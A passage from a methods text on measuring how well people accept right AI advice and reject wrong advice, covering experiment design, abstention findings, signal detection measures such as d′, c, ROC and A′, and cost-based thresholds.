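The order of the sessions matters because the effects of advice can outlast it. After 60 trials, Vicente and Matute told their participants that the AI was disconnected and had them continue alone. Those who had no information about the AI's accuracy still misclassified 19% of the kind of sample it had been getting wrong, compared with 3% of another, equally difficult kind. An unassisted session that comes second is therefore not a reliable baseline. Putting it first avoids this problem but gives people practice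 before they see any advice. The best compromise is often to vary the order and leave a long gap between sessions.

Finally, an experimenter can give advice to one group and none to another. Nobody has to answer twice and the system doesn't influence the baseline, but the comparison shows only the net effect. For example, people like reviewer A would get 20 of the 40 wrong-advice cases right without advice and 16 with it. The advice could have led them to abandon 4 right answers, or to abandon 8 and correct 4 wrong ones. Asking for a judgement before showing the advice would separate these possibilities. A study with enough participants can combine the methods by adding an unassisted group and asking only some of the assisted reviewers for an initial judgement.

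### How many recommendations are wrong

With a realistic error frequency, a session may include very few wrong recommendations from which to calculate a correct-rejection rate. If a system is wrong 5% of the time, a session of 60 trials contains 3 errors. Experimenters often raise the error frequency for this reason. Schemmer and colleagues used an AI that was 86% accurate, but selected its advice so that 8 of each person's 16 recommendations were wrong. Von Felten and colleagues used two systems that were 82% and 73% accurate on test data, but showed 30 right and 30 wrong recommendations from each.

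Even 8 wrong recommendations per person leave few usable cases when the analysis depends on initial judgements. Participants in Schemmer and colleagues' study were right about 55% of the time before seeing the advice. If that rate was the same whether the advice was right or wrong, each person contributed only about four cases to each measure, so individual scores had wide margins of error.

Raising the error frequency also changes what counts as sensible behaviour. In the hotel-review experiment the advice was no better than chance, and people did slightly better on their own, so a participant who sensed this had good reason to ignore the advice. Relative AI reliance may therefore have been low partly because of how the cases were selected, and it might have been higher if 86% of the recommendations had been right. A sensible threshold also depends on how common errors are, so rates measured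 with 50% errors may not apply to a system with 14% errors.

### Natural and planted errors

Wrong recommendations can come from a real system or from the experimenter. In Raees and Papangelis's review, 15 experiments used real AI and 7 simulated it. Real errors have the advantage that reviewers will meet them in practice. But they often fall on difficult cases, where the reviewer is likely to be wrong too, so they tend to produce a lot of coincidental agreement.

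Planting errors lets the experimenter control where they appear and how obvious they are. Agudo and colleagues used nine cases with very clear evidence in their second experiment, and had the AI contradict that evidence in three. Participants who followed the AI in those three cases gave up an answer they could easily have found themselves. However, a real system might not make such mistakes, and a high correct-rejection rate for blatant errors doesn't guarantee that the same reviewers would catch subtle ones.

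The timing of errors also matters, because people who see a system fail early may stop trusting it. Vicente and Matute therefore put no errors in the first ten trials, and Agudo and colleagues put none in the first of their nine cases. In their earlier experiment, the only error always came last, so its effects can't be separated from those of practice or fatigue.

The pattern of errors can matter even when their number stays the same. Both of von Felten and colleagues' systems were wrong on half of the trials. Relative AI reliance averaged 0.55 and relative self-reliance 0.58 with the balanced system, compared with 0.12 and 0.75 with the one that favoured dengue. Participants had apparently noticed that the second system favoured one diagnosis and mostly stopped following its advice, even when it was right. But the instructions also described dengue as very rare in Europe, which gave people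 a reason to doubt that diagnosis whatever they thought of the system. Readers therefore need to know the pattern of errors as well as the error rate.

### What reviewers know about the system

Telling reviewers how accurate the system is can change how they treat its advice, and the wording may matter. Vicente and Matute told one group of students that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, told another that 80% were correct, and gave a third no figure. The true error rate was 10 in 60, or about 17%. On the samples with wrong advice, the first group made errors 13% of the time, the second 20% and the third 29%, so their correct-rejection rates were 87%, 80% and 71%. All three groups accepted nearly all the right advice, so the extra caution did not visibly lead students to reject it.

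The difference between "20% wrong" and no information was statistically clear only in the second half of the trials. The difference between the two wordings was not significant, so the experiment is better evidence for giving a warning than for any particular phrasing. Students who were given no figure estimated the error rate quite well afterwards, at 22% on average. They seem to have known roughly how often the AI was wrong but not to have used that knowledge during the trials.

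An experimenter who raises the error frequency has to decide whether to tell participants the AI's accuracy, which no longer matches the accuracy of the advice they will get. Schemmer and colleagues' AI was 86% accurate, but they gave participants no accuracy figure. Agudo and colleagues gave none either, because officials who work with such systems usually don't receive one.

Feedback raises a similar problem, because reviewers who learn the right answer after every trial can work out how often the system is wrong and on which kinds of case. Such feedback suits a study of how people learn to use a system. Withholding it is more realistic for settings where the right answer emerges months later or never, as often happens in medicine and criminal justice. Schemmer and colleagues compromised by giving feedback on two training reviews and none on the 16 that counted.

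People's responses to advice can change during the trials even without feedback. Vicente and Matute's uninformed students followed the wrong advice more often in the second half of the assisted trials than in the first, although they received no feedback on their answers. Experimenters should therefore record the order of the trials and check whether the rates change over the course of them.

### Which responses to allow

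The simplest design offers two buttons, accept and reject. Agudo and colleagues used "confirm" and "modify" because they were imitating RisCanvi, a system that predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Confirming took one click, while modifying meant choosing a new answer from a list. An interface like this may favour acceptance because it takes less work. Asking participants to enter a full answer whether or not they accept the advice removes this difference in effort.

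A middle option can also let participants reject wrong advice without giving the right answer. The AI in that experiment rated the probability of guilt as either high or low, but participants who modified its rating could also choose "medium". When the AI was wrong, 25 of the 150 participants ended up with its answer, so the correct-rejection rate was 83%. But only 58 participants (39%) gave the right answer. The other 67 (about 45%) moved to "medium", apparently because they doubted the advice but weren't confident enough to say the opposite.

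### Abstention

Reviewers may also want to answer "I don't know", which in a hospital could mean asking for a second opinion or another test. If an experiment forces everyone to give an answer, unsure reviewers have to guess, and researchers can't tell whether advice makes people less willing to admit doubt.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. Each person answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. The researchers chose details that written sources rarely mention, so that the language model they used would almost always get them wrong. Only some participants could consult the model. Everyone typed their own answers and could leave a question blank or say they didn't know. A hesitant guess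 such as "green?" counted as an answer.

In the first experiment, people without AI abstained on 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it abstained on 6%. A replication with stored wrong answers, which ruled out technical failures, gave 44% and 3%. Three larger experiments then varied whether money was at stake. Participants in the paid versions gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for abstaining:

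| Experiment | Money at stake | Abstained without AI | Abstained with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request, with confidence ratings | No | 17% | 1% |
| | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| Advice on request, payment reminder on every question | No | 32% | 2% |
| | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| Advice shown automatically | No | 35% | 1% |
| | Yes | 39% | 7% |

Access to AI also made people more confident and less accurate. In the experiment with confidence ratings, when no money was at stake, average confidence was 76 out of 100 with AI and 30 without. The share of right answers was 10% with AI and 28% without. People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some right answers with wrong ones, as well as leading people to answer some questions they would have skipped. Each group contained different people, so it is impossible to tell which answers changed.

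Payment made participants ask for advice less often and answer more accurately when they had access to it. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of payment on abstention, but they found no sign of this in any of the three experiments. Participants were also less cautious with AI, which cost them money. They gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, so answering paid only if the answer was more likely right than wrong. In the experiment with confidence ratings, both paid groups would have done better by never answering. Those without AI answered 33% of the questions correctly and 46% incorrectly, losing about 1.3 cents per question. Those with AI answered 17% correctly and 81% incorrectly, losing about 6.4 cents per question.

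The main limitation is that the advice was almost always wrong. Abstaining less often is reasonable when a system is usually right, and Marcoccia and colleagues say nobody has yet tested whether abstention falls as sharply in that case. The experiments also included too little correct advice to give a useful hit rate.

The four-outcome table has no cell for abstentions, so a study that allows them needs a rule for scoring them. Suppose a reviewer gets 40 wrong recommendations, accepts 20, rejects 10 and abstains on 10. The correct-rejection rate is 25% if abstentions count as failures to reject, 50% if they count as rejections, and 33% if the analysis drops them. Counting them as rejections makes sense if every abstention sends the case to somebody else, but then an abstention on right advice must count as a false rejection. It is safest to report the shares accepted, rejected and left undecided,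 separately for right and wrong advice.

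## Calculating the rates, sensitivity and response bias

The calculation needs four counts for each reviewer: the number of right recommendations, the number of those the reviewer accepted, and the same two counts for wrong recommendations. In this section, H is the hit rate, F is the false-acceptance rate, and accepting a recommendation is the "yes" response.

### From counts to d′ and c

Each rate first has to become a z-score, the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the curve to its left. For example, 90% of the curve lies to the left of 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, so z(0.90) = 1.28. A rate of 0.50 gives a z-score of 0, and lower rates give negative scores. In Excel the function is NORM.S.INV, and in the statistics language R it is qnorm. The formulas are then:

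d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 144 of 160 | 128 of 160 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 24 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| H | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| F | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| z(H) | 1.28 | 0.84 |
| z(F) | 0.25 | −0.84 |
| d′ | 1.03 | 1.68 |
| c | −0.77 | 0 |

The formulas follow from the picture of two bell curves and a threshold. A accepts 90% of right advice, so A's threshold lies 1.28 standard deviations to the left of the right-advice peak. A also accepts 60% of wrong advice, so the same threshold lies 0.25 standard deviations to the left of the wrong-advice peak. The distance between the peaks is d′, which is 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.03. A's threshold is 0.77 to the left of the midpoint between the peaks, so c is −0.77. B's threshold is at the midpoint, so B's c is 0.

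One can also calculate the rates from d′ and c. If Φ is the function that turns a z-score into a rate, then H = Φ(d′/2 − c) and F = Φ(−d′/2 − c). One can use these equations to predict what a reviewer's rates would be with a different threshold.

A d′ below zero means the reviewer accepted wrong advice more often than right advice. This can happen by chance when there are few trials, or because somebody mixed up the buttons.

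Papers define c in different ways, so published values need some care. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, warn that some authors leave out the minus sign, which reverses the meaning of every value. Landy measures c from the peak of the noise curve (here, wrong advice) instead of the midpoint. By that definition A's c is −0.25 and B's is 0.84, although B favours neither response. Older papers often report β, the height of the right-advice curve divided by the height of the wrong-advice curve at the threshold. A's β is 0.45 and B's is 1. Stanislaw and Todorov note that β varies with sensitivity and c does not, which is one reason many researchers now prefer c. When c is measured from the midpoint, a value of 0 means that a person favours neither response, which is not necessarily the best strategy.

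### The receiver operating characteristic

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) graph plots the false-acceptance rate along the bottom and the hit rate up the side, each from 0 to 1. Each reviewer is a point on the graph, with A at 0.60 across and 0.90 up, and B at 0.20 across and 0.80 up. A perfect reviewer would be in the top left corner. Anyone who accepts right and wrong advice equally often is on the diagonal from bottom left to top right, and someone who accepts everything is in the top right corner.

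If a reviewer's threshold changes but their sensitivity stays the same, their point moves along a curve that starts in the bottom left corner, bows towards the top left and ends in the top right. The value of d′ determines which curve the point is on, and c determines its position on that curve. A's curve passes through a hit rate of 0.57 at a false-acceptance rate of 0.20, then 0.69 at 0.30 and 0.90 at 0.60. B's curve lies above A's throughout. If B relaxed the threshold enough to accept 60% of wrong advice, as A does, B would accept about 97% of right advice.

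If the axes show z-scores instead of rates, the curves become straight lines. Moving the threshold by one standard deviation changes both z-scores by one, so in the standard model the lines have a slope of 1. Researchers can test the model by checking whether the slope they measure is close to 1.

### Rates of 0 and 1

Suppose a reviewer gets ten wrong recommendations and rejects all of them. F is 0, and its z-score is minus infinity, because no finite threshold would reject everything on the wrong-advice curve. This would make d′ infinite, but a more likely explanation for the perfect record is that ten trials were too few for a mistake to show up.

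A rate of 0 or 1 has no finite z-score, and the usual remedy is the log-linear correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the number of trials, separately for right and wrong advice. If a reviewer accepted none of 10 wrong recommendations, the false-alarm rate F becomes 0.5 ÷ 11, or about 0.045, and its z-score is −1.69. If the reviewer also accepted 32 of 40 right recommendations, the hit rate H becomes 32.5 ÷ 41, or about 0.79, and the sensitivity d′ is about 2.5.

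The corrected d′ depends heavily on the length of the session. With the same hit rate and no false acceptances, it would be 2.2 after five wrong recommendations and 3.4 after a hundred. It is therefore a poor basis for comparing people who saw different numbers of errors.

Another common correction changes only the extreme rates, replacing 0 with 0.5 ÷ n and 1 with (n − 0.5) ÷ n, where n is the number of trials of that type. In *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects on estimated values*, Hautus (1995) compared this correction with the log-linear one by simulating 10,000 experiments for each of many combinations of sensitivity, threshold and number of trials. The log-linear correction usually had the smaller error and always underestimated sensitivity, while the other correction could overestimate or underestimate it. Errors were largest for observers who said "yes"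 to nearly everything. With a true d′ of 1, a false-alarm rate of 95% and 100 trials, correcting only the extreme rates gave an average d′ of 0.56.

Suero, Privado and Botella (2017), in *Methods to estimate the variance of some indices*, instead chose the second correction, citing Kadlec's objection that Hautus had simulated unrealistically extreme observers. The objection is weaker for research on advice, where people who accept almost everything are a central concern. Stanislaw and Todorov report that advocates of the log-linear correction apply it to everyone, whether or not a rate is extreme. This treats all reviewers alike and lowers d′ only slightly when there are many trials, from 1.03 to 1.02 for A and from 1.68 to 1.65 for B.

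But the log-linear correction has its own problem when right recommendations far outnumber wrong ones. For the reviewer who accepted all 200 recommendations without looking, the corrected rates of accepting right and wrong recommendations are 160.5 ÷ 161 = 0.997 and 40.5 ÷ 41 = 0.988, which give a d′ of 0.49. The reviewer seems to have some ability to judge the advice only because half a trial is a bigger share of 41 than of 161. Stanislaw and Todorov note that most researchers set d′ to 0 when both rates are 1 or both are 0. Another option is to make the additions proportional to the numbers of right and wrong recommendations. Adding 1.6 right recommendations and 0.4 wrong ones, and counting half of each as accepted, gives 0.995 for both rates and a d′ of 0.

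### How many wrong recommendations are enough

B's hit rate and correct-rejection rate are both 0.80, but the first comes from 160 trials and the second from only 40. A confidence interval shows the difference. The Wilson interval works well for rates, including those near 0 or 1. For a rate p from n trials, its 95% limits are:

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

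The interval for B's hit rate is about 0.73 to 0.85, and the interval for B's correct-rejection rate is about 0.65 to 0.89, so B might let through anywhere from about a tenth to about a third of the system's errors. For the reviewer who rejected all ten wrong recommendations, the interval for the correct-rejection rate is 0.72 to 1. The simpler textbook formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), would give that reviewer an interval of zero width.

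The simpler formula is still good enough for planning. The product p(1 − p) is never more than 0.25, so the margin of error is at most about 1 ÷ √n. Turned round, this gives a rough rule:

wrong recommendations needed ≈ 1 ÷ (margin of error)²

Estimating the rate with a margin of error of 10 percentage points requires about 100 wrong recommendations, and a margin of 5 points requires about 400. If the true rate is near 0.80, about 60 are enough for the 10-point margin and about 250 for the 5-point margin. The total number of trials is the number of wrong recommendations divided by the system's error rate, so 100 wrong recommendations require 2,000 trials if the system is wrong 5% of the time.

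An 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups at the usual 5% significance level requires up to about 4 ÷ (difference)² wrong recommendations per group, or 400 for a difference of 0.10 (10 percentage points). In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, each of the four displays had about 240 wrong recommendations if equal numbers of participants saw each one, enough to detect a difference of about 13 points. The correct-rejection rate fell by about 8 points between the bare verdict and the full display, too little for an experiment of that size to detect reliably.

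Sensitivity has a margin of error too. Suero and colleagues give a standard approximation:

variance of d′ ≈ H(1 − H) ÷ [n(right) × φ(z(H))²] + F(1 − F) ÷ [n(wrong) × φ(z(F))²]

Here φ is the height of the bell curve at the given z-score, and the square root of the variance is the standard error. For B the first term is 0.013 and the second is 0.051, so the 40 wrong recommendations account for 80% of the variance. The 95% interval is about 1.19 to 2.18 for B's d′ of 1.68, and about 0.55 to 1.50 for A's d′ of 1.03.

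The difference in sensitivity between A and B is 0.66, with an interval from −0.03 to 1.34. Even 200 trials each are therefore not quite enough to show that B is better than A at telling right advice from wrong. They are enough to show that B rejects more wrong advice, because B's correct-rejection rate of 0.80 is too far above A's 0.40 to be due to chance. In general, a difference in sensitivity takes more data to establish than a difference in threshold.

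Suero and colleagues simulated 72 combinations of sensitivity, threshold and number of trials, 100,000 times each, and found that the approximation can severely overestimate the variance. They recommend a method by Miller that goes through every possible number of acceptances, converts each to a z-score and weights it by its probability. Real people may also vary more than any of these formulas allow, because the formulas assume that a reviewer is equally alert and equally strict on every trial, which no one is. *Variation of d′ estimates in two versions of the A-Not A task* reports that a small group of people, tested many times under controlled conditions, varied more than the theory predicted.

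### Why rates should not be pooled across people

Calculating a single d′ from everyone's combined trials can badly understate how well people judge advice, though it avoids the problem of having so few wrong recommendations per person. Suppose one reviewer has a hit rate of 0.95 and a false-acceptance rate of 0.50, and another has rates of 0.50 and 0.05. The first is lenient and the second strict, but each has a d′ of 1.64. Their average rates are 0.725 and 0.275, which give a d′ of 1.20.

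Both reviewers are on the same ROC curve. Because the curve bows upwards, the average of their two points, halfway along the straight line between them, falls below it. Pooling also hides the difference in strictness. The reviewers have c values of −0.82 and +0.82, but the pooled c is 0, as though both were neutral. Stanislaw and Todorov therefore advise combining only people with similar sensitivity and bias, but researchers can rarely check for this similarity when each person has done only a few trials.

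This matters most when an experiment changes how much people differ from one another. If a new explanation made some people more trusting and others more suspicious without changing anyone's sensitivity, the pooled d′ would fall, and the explanation would seem to have made people worse at judging the advice.

The alternative is to calculate each person's d′ and average the results, but this is also biased when sessions are short. Suppose each of these reviewers sees eight right and eight wrong recommendations, as participants did in the hotel-review experiment. The strict reviewer will usually accept none of the wrong ones, and the log-linear correction then lowers d′. Over many repetitions, the strict reviewer's estimates average about 1.36, and by symmetry so do the lenient reviewer's. Recruiting more people like them would not bring the average closer to 1.64. Hautus (1997), in *Calculating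 estimates of sensitivity from group data*, compared averaging with pooling to find out when each is less biased.

Pooling trials also makes the intervals too narrow. Fifty people who each judge eight wrong recommendations provide 400 decisions, but these are not independent, since a trusting person tends to accept all eight. Medical researchers have the same problem when they observe each patient several times, and *Methods for calculating sensitivity and specificity of clustered data* (2012), a tutorial for radiologists, covers the statistical remedies. A common adjustment divides the number of decisions by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number per person and ρ is the correlation between two decisions by the same person. With m = 8 and a modest ρ of 0.1, the 400 decisions provide about as much information as 235 independent ones. The planning rules above therefore give minimum numbers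 when the trials come from many people.

### Multilevel and Bayesian models

A multilevel model avoids the choice between pooling and averaging by estimating the group and its members together. *Functions for traditional and multilevel approaches to signal detection theory* (2009) argues for this approach over the traditional one of calculating measures for each person, and provides a function for it in R. The model starts from the two equations that turn d′ and c back into rates and writes them as one:

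probability that reviewer j accepts recommendation i = Φ(d′ⱼ × xᵢ − cⱼ)

Here xᵢ is +½ if the recommendation is right and −½ if it is wrong. For reviewer A, a right recommendation gives Φ(1.03 × ½ + 0.77) = Φ(1.28) = 0.90, which is A's hit rate, and a wrong one gives 0.60, which is A's false-acceptance rate. This model is called a probit regression, and most statistical software can fit it.

The second level describes how reviewers differ:

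d′ⱼ ~ Normal(μ_d, σ_d)

cⱼ ~ Normal(μ_c, σ_c)

Individual sensitivities follow a bell curve with mean μ_d and standard deviation σ_d, and individual biases follow a second bell curve with its own mean and standard deviation. The model estimates all four values together from everyone's trials. In the example of the lenient and strict reviewers, it can attribute the variation to bias (c) and keep the average sensitivity near 1.64.

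The model's estimate for each person is a compromise between that person's own data and the group's. The reviewer who rejected all ten wrong recommendations gets a finite d′ without any correction, because the model combines those ten trials with data from other reviewers. An estimate based on 10 trials moves further towards the group average than one based on 200, which stays close to the person's own data.

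To test whether an explanation changed people's judgement or only their willingness to accept advice, researchers can extend the equation by letting μ_d and μ_c each take different values with and without the explanation. They can also add a term for each recommendation, since some wrong advice convinces almost everyone. Without that term, the results strictly apply only to the cases in the experiment, and researchers could mistake the effect of a few unusually persuasive errors for a general weakness in the reviewers.

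In a Bayesian version, researchers also specify prior distributions, describing how plausible they consider different values of the means and spreads before seeing the data. The analysis produces a posterior distribution, an updated range of plausible values, which lets researchers make direct statements such as "there is a 93% probability that sensitivity was higher with the explanation". Peters and Scharlau's study of reliance on AI advice, described below, uses a Bayesian analysis.

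When these models are fitted to few participants, the priors can strongly affect the estimated spread between people. Pulling estimates towards the average improves them overall but can make the estimate worse for someone who really is unusual. A hospital that wants to know whether a particular dermatologist overlooks the program's errors should therefore give that person more trials rather than rely on an estimate based partly on colleagues' results. The equation above still assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide.

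### Testing the equal-variance assumption

The curves need not be equally wide. For example, right recommendations might range from obviously sound to barely credible, while wrong ones all seem mildly doubtful. Selker (2019) points out that the signal curve is often wider in studies of recognition memory, where people say whether they have seen an item before. Researchers can't assume either way whether the same holds for advice.

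If the widths differ, d′ changes with the threshold. For example, a reviewer's right-advice curve might be 1.25 times as wide as the wrong-advice curve, with its peak 1.5 units higher (one unit is the standard deviation of the wrong-advice curve). With a lenient threshold, the reviewer might accept 98% of right advice and 84% of wrong advice, giving a d′ of 1.0. With a strict threshold, the rates might be 50% and 7%, giving a d′ of 1.5, although the reviewer's ability to judge the advice is the same. A warning message that only made people stricter would therefore appear to have improved their judgement, and extra trials would make this false result more precise without correcting it.

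Accept/reject decisions cannot show whether the curves have unequal widths. As Selker explains, the model with unequal widths has three unknowns (the distance between the curves, the threshold and the ratio of the widths), but each reviewer's decisions give only two rates. Many combinations of the three unknowns fit those rates perfectly.

Confidence ratings supply the missing information. Suppose reviewer B chooses between "definitely accept", "probably accept", "probably reject" and "definitely reject". The researcher first counts only the definite acceptances as acceptances and calculates both rates. The next step counts the probable acceptances too, and the last counts everything except a definite rejection. Each step acts as a more lenient threshold, so four ratings give three points on the ROC curve. B's answers might look like this:

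| Counted as acceptance | Right advice (of 160) | Wrong advice (of 40) | H | F | z(H) | z(F) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely accept | 93 | 2 | 0.58 | 0.05 | 0.21 | −1.64 | 1.85 |
| Also probably accept | 128 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.84 | −0.84 | 1.68 |
| Also probably reject | 150 | 20 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 1.53 | 0.00 | 1.53 |

d′ falls as the threshold becomes more lenient, whereas it would be about the same in every row if the curves were equally wide. Plotted as z-scores, the three points lie close to a straight line with a slope of about 0.81. Stanislaw and Todorov explain that this slope equals the width of the noise curve divided by the width of the signal curve, so B's impressions of right advice would be about 1.24 times as spread out as those of wrong advice. But the first row is based on two false acceptances, so these data are only weak evidence that the slope differs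 from 1.

Landy notes that ordinary regression is unsuitable for fitting the line because both coordinates contain sampling error. Maximum likelihood is better: it finds the parameters that make the observed ratings most probable. Empty rating categories cause the same problem as rates of 0 and 1. Hautus suggests training people to use the whole scale and merging neighbouring categories where needed, which usually makes a correction unnecessary.

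The ratings also have to form a scale from "reject" to "accept". In *More Isn't Always Better*, participants rated confidence in their own prediction from 1 to 7. A high rating could therefore go with agreeing or disagreeing with the AI, so the ratings alone don't form that scale. In a yes/no task, a researcher can build it by combining the decision with the rating, from a disagreement rated 7 to an agreement rated 7. That gives 14 categories, far too many for a session with a handful of wrong recommendations, so the researcher would have to merge most of them.

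### Area under the curve and A′

With several points on the ROC curve, researchers can measure sensitivity by the area under it. An area of 0.5 means the reviewer cannot tell right advice from wrong, and an area of 1 means they can do so perfectly. The area also equals the share of pairs in which the reviewer would pick the right recommendation if they saw it beside a wrong one and had to choose between them.

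There are three common ways to calculate it, with different assumptions:

- **Straight lines between the points.** This assumes nothing about the shape of the bell curves but usually underestimates the area, because the true curve bows above the lines. For B's ratings it gives 0.86.
- **A fitted curve, written A_z.** This assumes bell curves but lets their widths differ. It equals Φ(intercept ÷ √(1 + slope²)), using the line through the z-scores. For B it gives 0.88, and Stanislaw and Todorov recommend it as the general choice when ratings are available.
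- **A conversion from d′.** This is Φ(d′ ÷ √2) and needs only one pair of rates, but it assumes equal widths, like d′ itself. It gives 0.77 for A and 0.88 for B.

The area describes what a reviewer could do across all thresholds, so it does not measure how strict the reviewer is in practice. The lenient and strict reviewers from the pooling example would have the same area, although the lenient one accepts half of all wrong advice and the strict one accepts a twentieth. Papers that report the area still need to report the hit rate and correct-rejection rate.

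A′ (pronounced "A-prime") is an older estimate of the area from a single pair of rates. When H is at least as large as F:

A′ = 0.5 + (H − F)(1 + H − F) ÷ [4H(1 − F)]

This gives 0.77 for A and 0.875 for B. One advantage of A′ is that it needs no correction when F is 0 or H is 1. The reviewer with a hit rate of 0.80 and no false acceptances gets an A′ of 0.95. However, that figure is the same whether the reviewer judged ten wrong recommendations or a thousand, so A′ avoids the infinite value but doesn't make up for the shortage of evidence behind it.

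Many researchers also choose A′ because they regard it as nonparametric, or free of assumptions about the shape of the curves. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (Son and Bolton, 2025) describes it this way and uses it to score whether explanations from film recommendation systems are true of the film and of the viewer's tastes. But the formula does assume symmetry, because replacing H with 1 − F and F with 1 − H leaves A′ unchanged, which makes every ROC curve with a constant A′ symmetrical. Bell curves of unequal width produce lopsided ROC curves, which A′ cannot represent.

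A′ also depends on the threshold if the standard model is correct. The lenient and strict reviewers both have an A′ of 0.84, but someone with the same d′ of 1.64 and a neutral threshold has an A′ of 0.87. Stanislaw and Todorov report that specialists disagree about A′. Macmillan and Creelman argue against using it, while Donaldson suggests that it may estimate sensitivity better than d′ when the widths differ. For a study with only accept/reject decisions, d′ is the better default because its assumptions are explicit. If the conclusion depends on the widths, the remedy is to collect ratings.

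### What to report

A paper that measures how people judge advice should include:

- the number of right and wrong recommendations each reviewer saw, and how many of each they accepted, ideally as trial-by-trial data
- the hit rate and correct-rejection rate with 95% intervals that allow for repeated decisions by the same person
- d′ and c with their intervals, the formula for c, and whether the values come from individual calculations, pooled trials or a multilevel model
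- any correction for rates of 0 or 1, and how many reviewers had such rates
- the full equation of any multilevel model, including terms for individual recommendations, and the priors if it is Bayesian
- whether the study tested the equal-variance assumption, with the slope and its interval if it did
- the method behind any area under the curve, and the wording of the confidence scale

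## Judging whether the rates are good enough

A hit rate of 0.80 and a correct-rejection rate of 0.80 can be excellent or worse than useless, depending on how often the system is wrong, how serious each kind of mistake is, and how well the person and the system would each do alone.

### When errors are rare

In the example so far, 20% of the program's recommendations were wrong. Suppose a better program makes 1,000 recommendations and only 20 are wrong, an error frequency of 2%. If reviewers A and B keep the same rates as before, they get these results:

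| | Needless rejections (of 980) | Errors caught (of 20) | Errors missed | Correct decisions | Rejections that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 98 | 8 | 12 | 89% | 7.5% |
| Reviewer B | 196 | 16 | 4 | 80% | 7.5% |
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 20 | 98% | – |

The person who does no reviewing has the highest accuracy, and B, who catches the most errors, has the lowest. B catches 16 errors and A catches 8, but a manager who looked only at the rejected cases would think them equally good, because about 7.5% of each reviewer's rejections are justified.

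Accuracy counts a needless rejection and a missed error as equally bad, which they rarely are. Let a needless rejection cost 1 unit (an unnecessary second opinion, for example) and a missed error cost k units. The total costs are then:

- Accepts everything: 20k
- Reviewer A: 98 + 12k
- Reviewer B: 196 + 4k

All three totals are 245 when k is 12.25. If a missed error is given less weight than that, accepting everything has the lowest total, and if it is given more, B does. A never has the lowest total on its own. Both reviewers make 12.25 needless rejections for every justified one (98 ÷ 8 or 196 ÷ 16), so their rejections lower the total only if catching one error is worth more than 12.25 needless rejections.

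Somebody who rejected all 1,000 recommendations would miss nothing and pay 980 units, which is less than B's total once k exceeds 196.

For any reviewer, the cost ratio at which rejecting starts to pay is:

break-even cost ratio = (right recommendations ÷ wrong recommendations) × (false-rejection rate ÷ correct-rejection rate)

The second fraction is 0.25 for both A and B, so only the error frequency matters in comparing them with someone who accepts everything:

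| Error frequency | Break-even cost ratio | Rejections that are justified |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 80% |
| 20% | 1 | 50% |
| 5% | 4.75 | 17% |
| 2% | 12.25 | 7.5% |
| 0.1% | 249.75 | 0.4% |

The table shows that an experiment in which half the advice is wrong can be misleading. A reviewer whose rejections are mostly right in the laboratory could, with the same skill, be wrong in 92% of rejections at work, where errors are rarer.

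### The best threshold

Reviewers' rates may change when errors become rarer, because reviewers can move their threshold for rejecting advice. The best threshold depends on how often the advice is wrong and how harmful it is to accept wrong advice or reject correct advice.

Suppose a recommendation has made some impression on the reviewer. Accepting it risks a missed error, and rejecting it risks a needless rejection. Accepting is the cheaper choice if:

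probability that it is right × 1 > probability that it is wrong × k

By Bayes' rule, the odds that a recommendation is right equal the odds before the reviewer looked at it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often right advice makes this impression than wrong advice does. If e is the error frequency, the reviewer should therefore accept when:

likelihood ratio > k × e ÷ (1 − e)

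The right-hand side is the best value of β, the ratio of the heights of the two curves at the threshold. This is the rule that Douer and Meyer used in their factory experiment, with right advice as the signal. When the two curves are bell-shaped and equally wide, the likelihood ratio at a distance x from the midpoint is exp(d′ × x), and taking logarithms gives the best response bias:

best c = ln[k × e ÷ (1 − e)] ÷ d′

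With errors at 2%, somebody with B's sensitivity of 1.68 should behave as follows:

| Cost of a missed error (k) | Best c | Needless rejections | Errors caught | Total cost | Cost of accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.31 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 19.4 | 20 |
| 12.25 | −0.82 | 47 | 10 | 168 | 245 |
| 49 | 0 | 196 | 16 | 392 | 980 |

If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, even an ideal reviewer with B's sensitivity should reject only about two recommendations in a thousand, and would hardly improve on the program. B's threshold, at the midpoint, is right only if a missed error is 49 times as bad as a needless rejection. A's lenient threshold is best for A's sensitivity when a missed error is about 22 times as bad.

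The best threshold changes with the stakes. *Removable Defects* (2026) applies a similar rule, dating back to Chow (1957), to systems that must either act on a case or escalate it. It calls the threshold "an economic quantity, not an engineering constant".

Often nobody can put a price on a missed error. An alternative is to decide how many needless rejections are tolerable and see how many errors the reviewer catches within that limit, which is how *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) sets up its model. In the notation used here:

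false-acceptance rate = z(1 − permitted false-rejection rate) − d′, converted back from a z-score to a rate

If the limit on needless rejections is 5% of right advice, or 49 per 1,000 recommendations, B's sensitivity is enough to catch about 10 of the 20 errors and A's is enough to catch about 5. This comparison doesn't require a cost ratio, but someone still has to choose the 5% limit.

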